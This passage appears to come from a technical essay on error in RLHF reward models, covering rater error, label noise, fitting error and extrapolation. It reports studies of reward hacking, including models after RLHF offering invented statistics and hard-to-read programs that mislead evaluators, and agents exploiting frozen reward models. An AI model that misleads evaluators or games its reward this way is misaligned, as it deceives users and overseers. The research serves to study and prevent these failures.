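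But this correction assumes that raters overvalue length in essays exactly as they do in maths. If readers of essays have good reasons to want more detail, the correction removes a real preference. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people likely have different biases on different tasks.

### Four outside standards

Tasks with checkable answers come closest to measuring q directly. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators ten minutes to judge a program and let them run it on their own tests. Before the model was trained with RLHF, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time, judged against an average of 34 unit tests per problem. Most of what people ask language models for, such as advice or essays, can't be checked this way. Even for programs, the tests cover only correctness, and a program that passes all of them may be unreadable.

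Rater error can be measured by comparing raters' answers with those of people given more time. The study's reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, and groups of three to five people with no time limit wrote its answer key. Evaluators with three minutes were wrong 40.8% of the time in one comparison and 42.9% in another, again before RLHF. Guessing between the two options would give an error rate of about 50%. These figures don't isolate the effect of time, because the evaluators also faced a language model's arguments for its answer, and pooling several readers probably made the key more accurate. Mistakes shared by the whole group would remain in the key, as with any key that people write.

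Three experts from the *SciArena* team reviewed 133 votes by the platform's users. They judged 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) acceptable but ambiguous, and 12 (9.0%) incorrect. With so few votes, sampling error alone means the true rate of incorrect votes could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The reviewers were also judging choices that users had already made, which may have made them more lenient than if they had chosen for themselves.

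A larger comparison is possible with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used it to compare the two groups and found large disagreement on individual pairs. Model rankings can hide this disagreement because they average over many pairs, so two groups can rank six models alike while disagreeing about many of the pairs. The disagreement matters here because reward models learn from the pairs. This kind of check is rare because few datasets allow it. *Whose Gold?* had to exclude PRISM, where no two people rate the same conversation, and HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without identifying the annotators. Experts also have personal preferences, so crowdworkers aren't necessarily wrong when they disagree with them.

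**Tool-assisted review.** The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, relabelled part of their own human-verified data in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones:

| Relabelling method | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
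| The same, with similar examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

If the original labels are right, unaided people got 19% of the objective pairs wrong, and the best assisted method got 7% wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests this is partly because annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem. But the original labels were also human judgments, so the table measures how well each method reproduces them. If a method repeated the original annotators' mistakes, those labels would count as correct. On subjective pairs, a label that differs from the original may not be a mistake.

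These error rates aren't comparable, because the tasks, raters and standards all differ. A 9% error rate for researchers voting on answers in their own field and a 41% rate for people skimming a long story in three minutes are both believable, but neither applies to human raters in general.

### Errors on the trained policy's outputs

All these rates also depend on which model wrote the outputs. RLHF can raise rater error by favouring outputs that raters overrate. It can also lower rater error, as the move to D did in the four-output example. Developers therefore need to measure rater error again on the trained policy's outputs.

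Wen and colleagues made an early measurement of rater error before and after RLHF. They trained two language models of about seven billion parameters, one to answer reading-comprehension questions and one to write programs. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot mostly wrote a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

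They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and sampled 250 questions for each task. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no one saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 |
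| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The 58.5% is higher than guessing would produce. Random slips can move evaluators towards chance but not past it, so at least some of these mistakes were systematic.

The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs had changed. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full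 set. The earlier model's program had failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So the flaws in the reward mattered, and RLHF itself wasn't making outputs misleading.

#### The failed replication

Those flaws may not have come from the raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the study's code that training had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to judge the shortened passages and estimated that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Because the policy usually lacked the information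 needed to answer correctly and the reward model could not identify the right answer, training could reward little besides plausibility.

Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the Chatbot Arena reward and, as in the original, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model had learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model with a longer context, and had it reason step by step. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased. With the newer model but the original truncated passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall.

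They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluation. For programming, they found a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the study provides little evidence about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

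*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They stand by their conclusion but now describe the setup as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build to study a particular fault. The original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention the truncation or the withheld passage as limitations.

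Despite this criticism, the evaluators had the full passage and accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF, so the table still measures rater error on those outputs. It is poor evidence that RLHF with a properly informed reward model would produce such outputs or, on the reading task, that the reward models learned their faults from raters. A reward model that isn't given the passage would fail to identify correct answers even with unlimited labels from perfect raters, and that failure is part of m − h, not h − q. The programming task's reward is more directly connected to raters because it imitated how they test programs. However, the task had no learned reward model, so it can't show how a reward model learns raters' mistakes.

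### Looking for the effects of raters' working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain, for instance from labelling disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. By its formula, if a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the supportive answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ.

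With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the supportive answer gains a reward lead of 0.12. Under a weak KL penalty of τ = 0.1, this small lead multiplies the odds of the supportive answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Raters who share working conditions may also make correlated judgments, which makes the shift harder to measure. In the paper's illustration, if the correlation within groups is 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

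All of these numbers are assumptions. The paper is a proposal and reports no data from raters or models. It cites evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but says there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers for RLHF. Its most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require companies' private records of who labelled what and when.

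Outsiders could instead audit the models. The audit would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early an answer offers validation and how often it suggests practical help. The planned pilot compares three successive training stages of an openly available model, Tulu 3 8B. If the emotional features were concentrated in answers about distress, strained raters could be the cause, but so could a company's deliberate choice of style or the data from an earlier training stage. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need records from the raters or an experiment that varies the raters' working conditions.

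## Error from having too few labels

Fitting error, the f − m term, would exist even if raters made no mistakes. Suppose the longer of two answers wins exactly half of all comparisons, so length has no effect on raters' choices. In a sample of 100 pairs, the longer answer will still win 60 or more about 3% of the time. A reward model fitted to a sample with a 60–40 split would score the longer answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With 10,000 pairs, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

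A reward model has to estimate thousands of numbers at once. In the simplest version described by Liu and colleagues, the language model turns each answer into a list of numbers called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training finds the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the differences between two answers' features. The list has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. If 4,096 weights had independent, normally distributed errors, about 186 of them would be off by more than two standard errors. These errors largely cancel out on ordinary answers, but optimization selects answers whose rewards they inflate.

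### The cost of random mistakes

Random labelling mistakes enlarge this error. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, and slips reverse a share e of the labels at random. Answer a then wins with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), and subtracting one half gives

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

Flipping each label with probability e multiplies option a's expected margin over an even split by 1 − 2e. If the comparison is close, the flips hardly change the standard error of a's recorded share, which is about 0.5/√n with n labels. Keeping the margin the same number of standard errors above zero therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

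| Share of labels flipped | Margin remaining | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

For example, if p is 55%, about 400 labels put the expected share two standard errors above one half. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the expected share falls to 52.5%, and the same margin takes about 1,600 labels, four times as many. The increase is proportionally larger for lopsided pairs. With p at 90%, the same flip rate raises the requirement about ninefold, but only from roughly 2 labels to 21, so close pairs still need far more labels.

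Nobody knows the rater error rate e precisely for real datasets. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, above 25%. We can also estimate e from how often raters agree. If every pair has a clear right answer and raters make mistakes independently, two raters agree on a share A = (1 − e)² + e² of pairs, so (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes an agreement rate of 73% for general instruction-following tasks, which would mean needing 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many labels as with error-free raters. Both estimates treat all noise as random mistakes, but some of it reflects differences in taste, and the inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied leaned in a particular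 direction.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a result with the same factor for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They bound the shortfall in reward by a multiple of

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound constant as e rises takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. The proof needs a known flip rate and a modified training loss. For each label, the new loss takes (1 − e) times the usual loss, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2e. Averaged over the random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels, so the estimated leads no longer shrink. The information that the flips destroyed is still gone, though, and only more labels can replace it.

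To test the effect of flips directly, Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons, and they call the datasets extremely noise invariant. That description is too strong for the lower end of the range. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, then 79% of it would be about 55%, and random guessing would reach 71% of the peak.

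The drop in accuracy is roughly what one would expect from having fewer labels. For close pairs, flipping 30% of labels is like discarding 84% of them, which halves the dataset about 2.6 times. On one of the four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling had raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model, so 2.6 halvings should lower it by about 6% to 12%. The measured drop was 6% to 15%.

Accuracy measures only whether the better answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues also looked at the predicted probabilities, which moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. Probabilities closer to 0.5 mean smaller score differences between answers. This matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where halving every score difference has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight, τ. It doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

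Flipped labels also cause less error when a dataset's good and bad answers are more different. Im and Li analyze training examples that fall into two clusters, one for each preferred response. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero until the share of flipped labels is almost one half. The gap between that threshold and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N examples. When the clusters overlap, reaching the same accuracy takes far more data. Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, on simple statements about a persona's traits, showed the same dependence on separation.

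### How fast the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on fitting error for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ C × √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ\* is the list of true weights, and θ̂ is the estimate that makes the observed choices most probable.
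- d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- B is the largest length that the list of weights can have, and L is the largest length of any answer's list of features. (Length here means the square root of the sum of squares.)
- γ is 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which is the variance of a rater's choice when one answer leads by LB.
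- λ is any positive number. It keeps the bound meaningful when some features never vary among the labelled pairs.
- C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.
- The double bars measure distance as √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)x), where x is the error in the weights and I is the identity matrix. Σ is the average, over labelled pairs, of the difference between the two answers' features multiplied by its own transpose.

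When λ is zero, which Zhu and colleagues allow if the labelled pairs vary in every relevant direction, this distance is the root-mean-square error in the predicted leads over the labelled pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons then halves the bound. With d = 4,096, the log(1/δ) term hardly matters, since it is about 3 for a failure probability of 5%. The size of the leads matters much more. When LB rises from 1 to 5, γ falls from 0.197 to 0.0066 and the bound grows about thirtyfold. If raters nearly always choose the same answer, their choices give little information about how large its lead is. Because C is unspecified, a developer can use the formula to work out how fast the bound shrinks as labels are added, but not how many labels to buy.

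Zhu and colleagues assume that raters choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the true reward setting the odds. Raters can therefore be inconsistent, but they have no shared bias. If real raters overvalue length, the estimate converges on weights that overvalue length, and the distance in the bound still goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the features are known and fixed and that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them, which rules out misfit. They say they fixed the features for simplicity, but in practice developers usually train the features along with the weights.

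Even under these assumptions, a small error on the labelled pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible answers in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, for any n above 1. This can happen when nearly all the labels go to a few pairs. If 9,999 labels compare A with B and one compares B with C, the root-mean-square error can be tiny even though C's score depends on a single label. In the same four-answer case, a method that penalizes poorly covered answers has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

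### Peak quality against the number of labels

Accuracy on held-out comparisons improves slowly as labels are added. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula, fitted to helpfulness data, in which each doubling of the dataset adds about one percentage point of accuracy. But accuracy on ordinary pairs only weakly predicts how a reward model will perform under optimization, as in the toy case of the slick answers.

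Aouad and colleagues measured the quality of optimized outputs instead. Gao and colleagues had also varied the number of labels but found no simple formula for its effect. In both studies the labels came from a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for the raters and whose scores define true quality. Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained their proxies from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

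They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user conversations, about a third of them on coding. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which they divided into 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in all. In the main condition, the answer with the higher gold score always won. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested each one on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. They ran best-of-n with many values of n and recorded each proxy's peak gain, which is the highest average gold reward at any n minus the average at n = 1.

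For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form

peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The figures for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion proxies were 98.9% and 97.2%. Reweighting the answers to imitate reinforcement learning, instead of using best-of-n, gave almost identical fits. The exact shape is less certain than these percentages suggest. A curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test couldn't tell the two apart. For the larger proxies, the test favoured the square root.

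On the fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 improves quality only about three quarters as much as increasing it from 600 to 1,200.

The gold model's labels were perfect in the main condition, so rater error was zero and the improvement came from having more data. But the result has limits as a measure of fitting error. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore combines the benefits of more comparisons and more varied prompts. It is also still rising at 300,000 comparisons, so it doesn't show how well the large-sample model m would perform or how much of the remaining gap is fitting error. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the best n. Developers don't have those scores, and one who chose n badly would get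 less than the peak.

### Where the square root of the logarithm comes from

Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes any given answer suitable with probability p. The policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove that, for any method of learning from M comparisons,

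gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

or, leaving out the constants, √(min(log M, K)). The minimum appears because there are two separate limits on the gain.

The first limit comes from how far the policy may move. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This agrees with best-of-n sampling, where the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n) and the divergence is close to log n.

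The number of labels sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They give the policy no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even a perfect judge choosing the best of these would gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

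Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the second limit is √(2 log 13), or about 2.26. The first limit reaches this value at K = 2.56 nats, roughly best-of-34, and optimizing further can't raise the bound. With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 4.17, which the first limit reaches at K = 8.7 nats. So the K at which the bound stops rising also grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. This levelling off doesn't by itself predict the fall in true quality seen in overoptimization.

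To show that the bound is nearly tight, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. Choosing from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. However, the simplified model leaves out most of what a reward model does, because it treats a new answer as a complete unknown. The trained proxies gave useful scores to new answers to new prompts. The theory uses p to represent this ability to generalize. It therefore suggests a shape for the curve, but the evidence for that shape comes from the experiment.

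### The same experiment with noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with random mistakes in the labels. The gold model's scores set the odds of each choice through the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Under best-of-n, the square-root-of-log curve still explained 95.1% of the variation for the 0.6-billion proxy and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion proxy, though plain log M fitted slightly better for the smaller one. They suggest that more comparisons are needed to average out the mistakes. In their theory, this kind of noise leaves the growth rate unchanged but lowers the gain that a given dataset guarantees.

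They plot the loss in peak gold reward without giving a figure, but the flip arithmetic allows a rough estimate. If mistakes had reversed 33.6% of labels uniformly, 300,000 labels on close pairs would have been as informative as 300,000 × (1 − 0.672)², or about 32,000, clean ones. On the noiseless curve, dropping from 300,000 labels to 32,000 loses about a third of the improvement made between 600 and 300,000. This estimate may well be too high, because Bradley-Terry mistakes fall mainly on pairs with similar gold scores, where preferring the wrong answer does little harm.

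A third of the labels were wrong, but the mistakes were random. The better answer was still more likely to win on every pair with unequal gold scores, so unlimited labels would recover the gold model's ranking. Rater error was therefore zero here too. If all 100,800 reversed labels had favored a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the proxies would have learned that preference more precisely from a larger dataset.

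### Comparing reward models with each other

Developers can look for fitting error without collecting new labels by training several reward models and seeing where their scores differ. Bai and colleagues split a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model while scoring the same outputs with the second. The two models' average scores were close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 sampled answers, after which the first model's average was higher. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

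The method works because both models approach the same m as the number of labels grows. Optimization selects outputs that the first model overrates by chance, and the second model will not tend to make the same chance errors. In the four-output example, f gave C a score of 1.4 and m gave it 0.8. A second model trained on fresh labels would score C at about 0.8 on average, revealing 0.6 of the 1.4 gap and none of the rater error. For D, it would reveal 0.3 of a gap of 2.8. A model trained on half the dataset also has more fitting error than one trained on all of it, so the split may exaggerate the problem in the model that developers use.

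Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same way. In one of their examples, which asked for an explanation of US presidential elections, one answer was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors (the real total is 538). Both models scored the second answer much higher, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because people wrote that answer, while the training data contained only model-written ones.

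A cheaper check is to train several models on the same labels with different random seeds, which change the starting values of some weights or the order of the examples. Where the models disagree, the labels don't determine the score. But this check misses part of the fitting error that splitting the labels can catch. If longer answers happened to win 60 of the 100 comparisons in the sample, every model is trained on those same 60 wins.

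*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out what disagreement measures. Suppose each of J models has an error c that they all share plus an independent error u of its own. Then

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of u

variance of the average score's error = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

If five models have errors with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.04, their disagreement is 0.032 and the error variance of their average is 1.008. Five other models with no shared error and an individual variance of 1 look less reliable because their disagreement is 0.8, 25 times as much, but the error variance of their average is only 0.2, about a fifth of the first group's.

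No analysis of the models' scores alone can recover c. If three models score an answer 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, its true quality could be 1.4, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, or it could be 0, with errors of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The paper proves this for any number of models by showing that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. It also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that the uncertainty estimated from an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual error.

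Detecting an error that models share requires an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key or a better judge, but random mistakes in that measure can look like a shared error. If researchers subtract one judge's score from the scores of five models, the judge's mistake appears in all five differences. Using two judges solves this if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the models' errors. Researchers compute the models' errors separately against each judge and keep only what varies together across the two sets.

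## Error on outputs the raters never saw

Extrapolation error, the m − h term, can be large on an optimized policy's answers even when it is small on the answers raters judged. Suppose a reward model gives the correct score to 99.9% of the reference policy's answers and overrates the other 0.1% by 10 points. Its average error on the labelled answers is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the policy learns to give only the kind of answer that is overrated, the average error on its outputs is 10, which is a thousand times as large, even though the reward model's scores have not changed.

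An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect errors on rare answers. About 0.2% of pairs contain a rare answer, so ranking all of them wrongly would lower the reward model's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of containing no rare answer.

### How optimization reaches rare outputs

At the start of reinforcement learning, a batch of 512 sampled answers has about a 40% chance of containing a rare answer. If it does, that answer's reward is far above the rest, so the update raises the probability of similar answers. These then appear more often in later batches, and each appearance raises their probability again. The labelled data still reflect the policy as it was at the start.

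Under a KL penalty, the endpoint of this process is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/τ). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that evaluating the optimized policy therefore amounts to an exponentially weighted prediction problem on the reference policy's answers. If all the ordinary answers have the same score and the rare ones score 10 higher, the weights work out as follows:

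| Penalty τ | Factor exp(10/τ) | Share of rare answers | Average error on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 148 | 12.9% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 9.57 |

The change is abrupt. The rare answers make up half of the policy's output at τ = 1.45, but a developer who had tried only τ = 5 would have seen almost nothing wrong.

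The bound that Tang and colleagues proved was far above the actual error in the four-output example, but here it is exact. The root-mean-square error on the labelled answers is √(0.001 × 10²), or 0.316, and the coverage coefficient of a policy that gives only rare answers is 31.6. The bound is their product, 10, which equals the actual error. It is exact because all of the error is on the answers the policy moves to.

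Rare outputs are not quite the same as unseen ones, though. A million comparisons would include about 2,000 rare answers, and a flexible reward model could learn from them that these answers are bad. In that case the original mistake was fitting error. It counts as extrapolation error only if it would remain even with unlimited labels, and few experiments can distinguish the two.

### Low test error and high regret

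In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) measure harm by regret, which is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. They prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

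These results sound contradictory, but a simple version with one prompt and a finite list of answers shows how both can hold. Suppose every answer has a probability of at least p in the labelled data, and the average absolute error is ε. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks a worse answer over the best one only if the errors on those two answers make up the difference in quality. Those errors contribute at least p times their sum to the average, so

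regret ≤ ε/p

With an average error of ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, regret is at most 10. To guarantee a regret of 0.1 or less, the average error would have to fall to 0.0001. So for any fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees that regret stays below a chosen limit.

The error can also stay fixed at 0.0001 while the data changes. If an answer overrated by 10 has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it adds only 0.0001 to the average error, and the policy can again lose 10. Whatever level of error a developer chooses, a bad answer can be rare enough to add less than that to the average.

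Coverage, meaning how much of the labelled data falls on the outputs a policy might produce, determines which of the two results matters in practice. The guarantee in the simple version requires every answer to have some probability in the labelled data, because an answer with none would not affect the average error. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee divides the average error by this probability, so it is useless unless that error is smaller than any test could measure.

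Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers regularize the policy, as RLHF does with its KL penalty. For example, suppose one answer in a million is overrated by 20. It adds 0.00002 to the average error, far less than the rare answers in the table. But under the exponential formula with τ = 1, its probability grows by a factor of 485 million before rescaling, and afterward it makes up about 99.8% of the policy's output. A stronger penalty would limit this growth, but it would also limit real improvements.

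These are results about what can happen. They don't tell developers how often ordinary preference data leave such gaps, which takes experiments.

### Perfect labels and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) removed rater error by using simulated robot tasks with a true reward function. A program labelled each comparison by that function, without random mistakes. To get a mix of good and bad attempts, they replaced between none and all of a well-trained controller's actions with random ones. They then trained a small neural network as the reward model on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 attempts.

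They then tested the reward model on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new attempts, and trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

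The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones (277 to 124 on the feeding task), so the training algorithm did not cause the failures.

In most of the feeding robot's labelled attempts, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both quantities fall as the spoon approaches from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. On the reaching task, fast arm movement was correlated with slightly higher true reward in the labelled attempts, and the optimized robot folded its arm and spun.

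Tien and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

More data helped the feeding robot a lot, so fitting error probably caused much of its poor performance with 780 comparisons. On the other two tasks, 67 times as many comparisons made little difference, as one would expect from extrapolation error. But I'm wary of attributing all of the remaining failure to extrapolation error.

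The comparisons reuse the same attempts, and the number of attempts grew only from 40 to 324, so the reward model's information grew much less than the number of comparisons did. One exception was a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. On that task, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once it had 7,140 comparisons.

A reward model that fits the labelled attempts better can extrapolate worse. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward model using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The larger model was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on situations in the labelled data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on situations that optimized policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

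Another of their tests isolates misfit, the part of m − h that comes from what a reward model can't represent. When they hid the food from the reward model on the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also couldn't see the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time.

Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the labelled situations, and performance got worse. They estimated the KL divergence for this penalty with a classifier trained in advance, and the policy seems to have exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's. Language-model developers can compute the divergence from the two policies' probabilities, so this failure doesn't directly apply to their penalty.

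### Frozen and continuing feedback

If a reward model errs because of which outputs were labeled, labeling different outputs should help even when the number of labels stays the same. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their method normally collects comparisons of short clips throughout training, so the reward model continues to be trained on the policy's current behavior. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. Both versions used 700 comparisons for the robots and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for the games. A program generated the labels from the true reward.

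The variant with early labels did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless volleys. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward. This is an extreme case of poor coverage, because the early clips came from an untrained agent that played at random.

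In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Each reward model had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the original agent's whole training. The new agent therefore had a fully trained reward model from its first step, while the original agent had started with one trained on 500 comparisons.

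This head start did not produce a significantly better score in any of the nine games. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The labels had covered the first agent's route through the game, and the new agent found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but it then recovered. They argue that once an agent starts to exploit a loophole, the annotator can see the behaviour in the clips and mark it down. A reward model that keeps changing may also give an agent less time to perfect any one exploit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

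Collecting more feedback as the policy changed didn't always work. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added labels on 10 new attempts by the latest policy, but their policies still performed badly.

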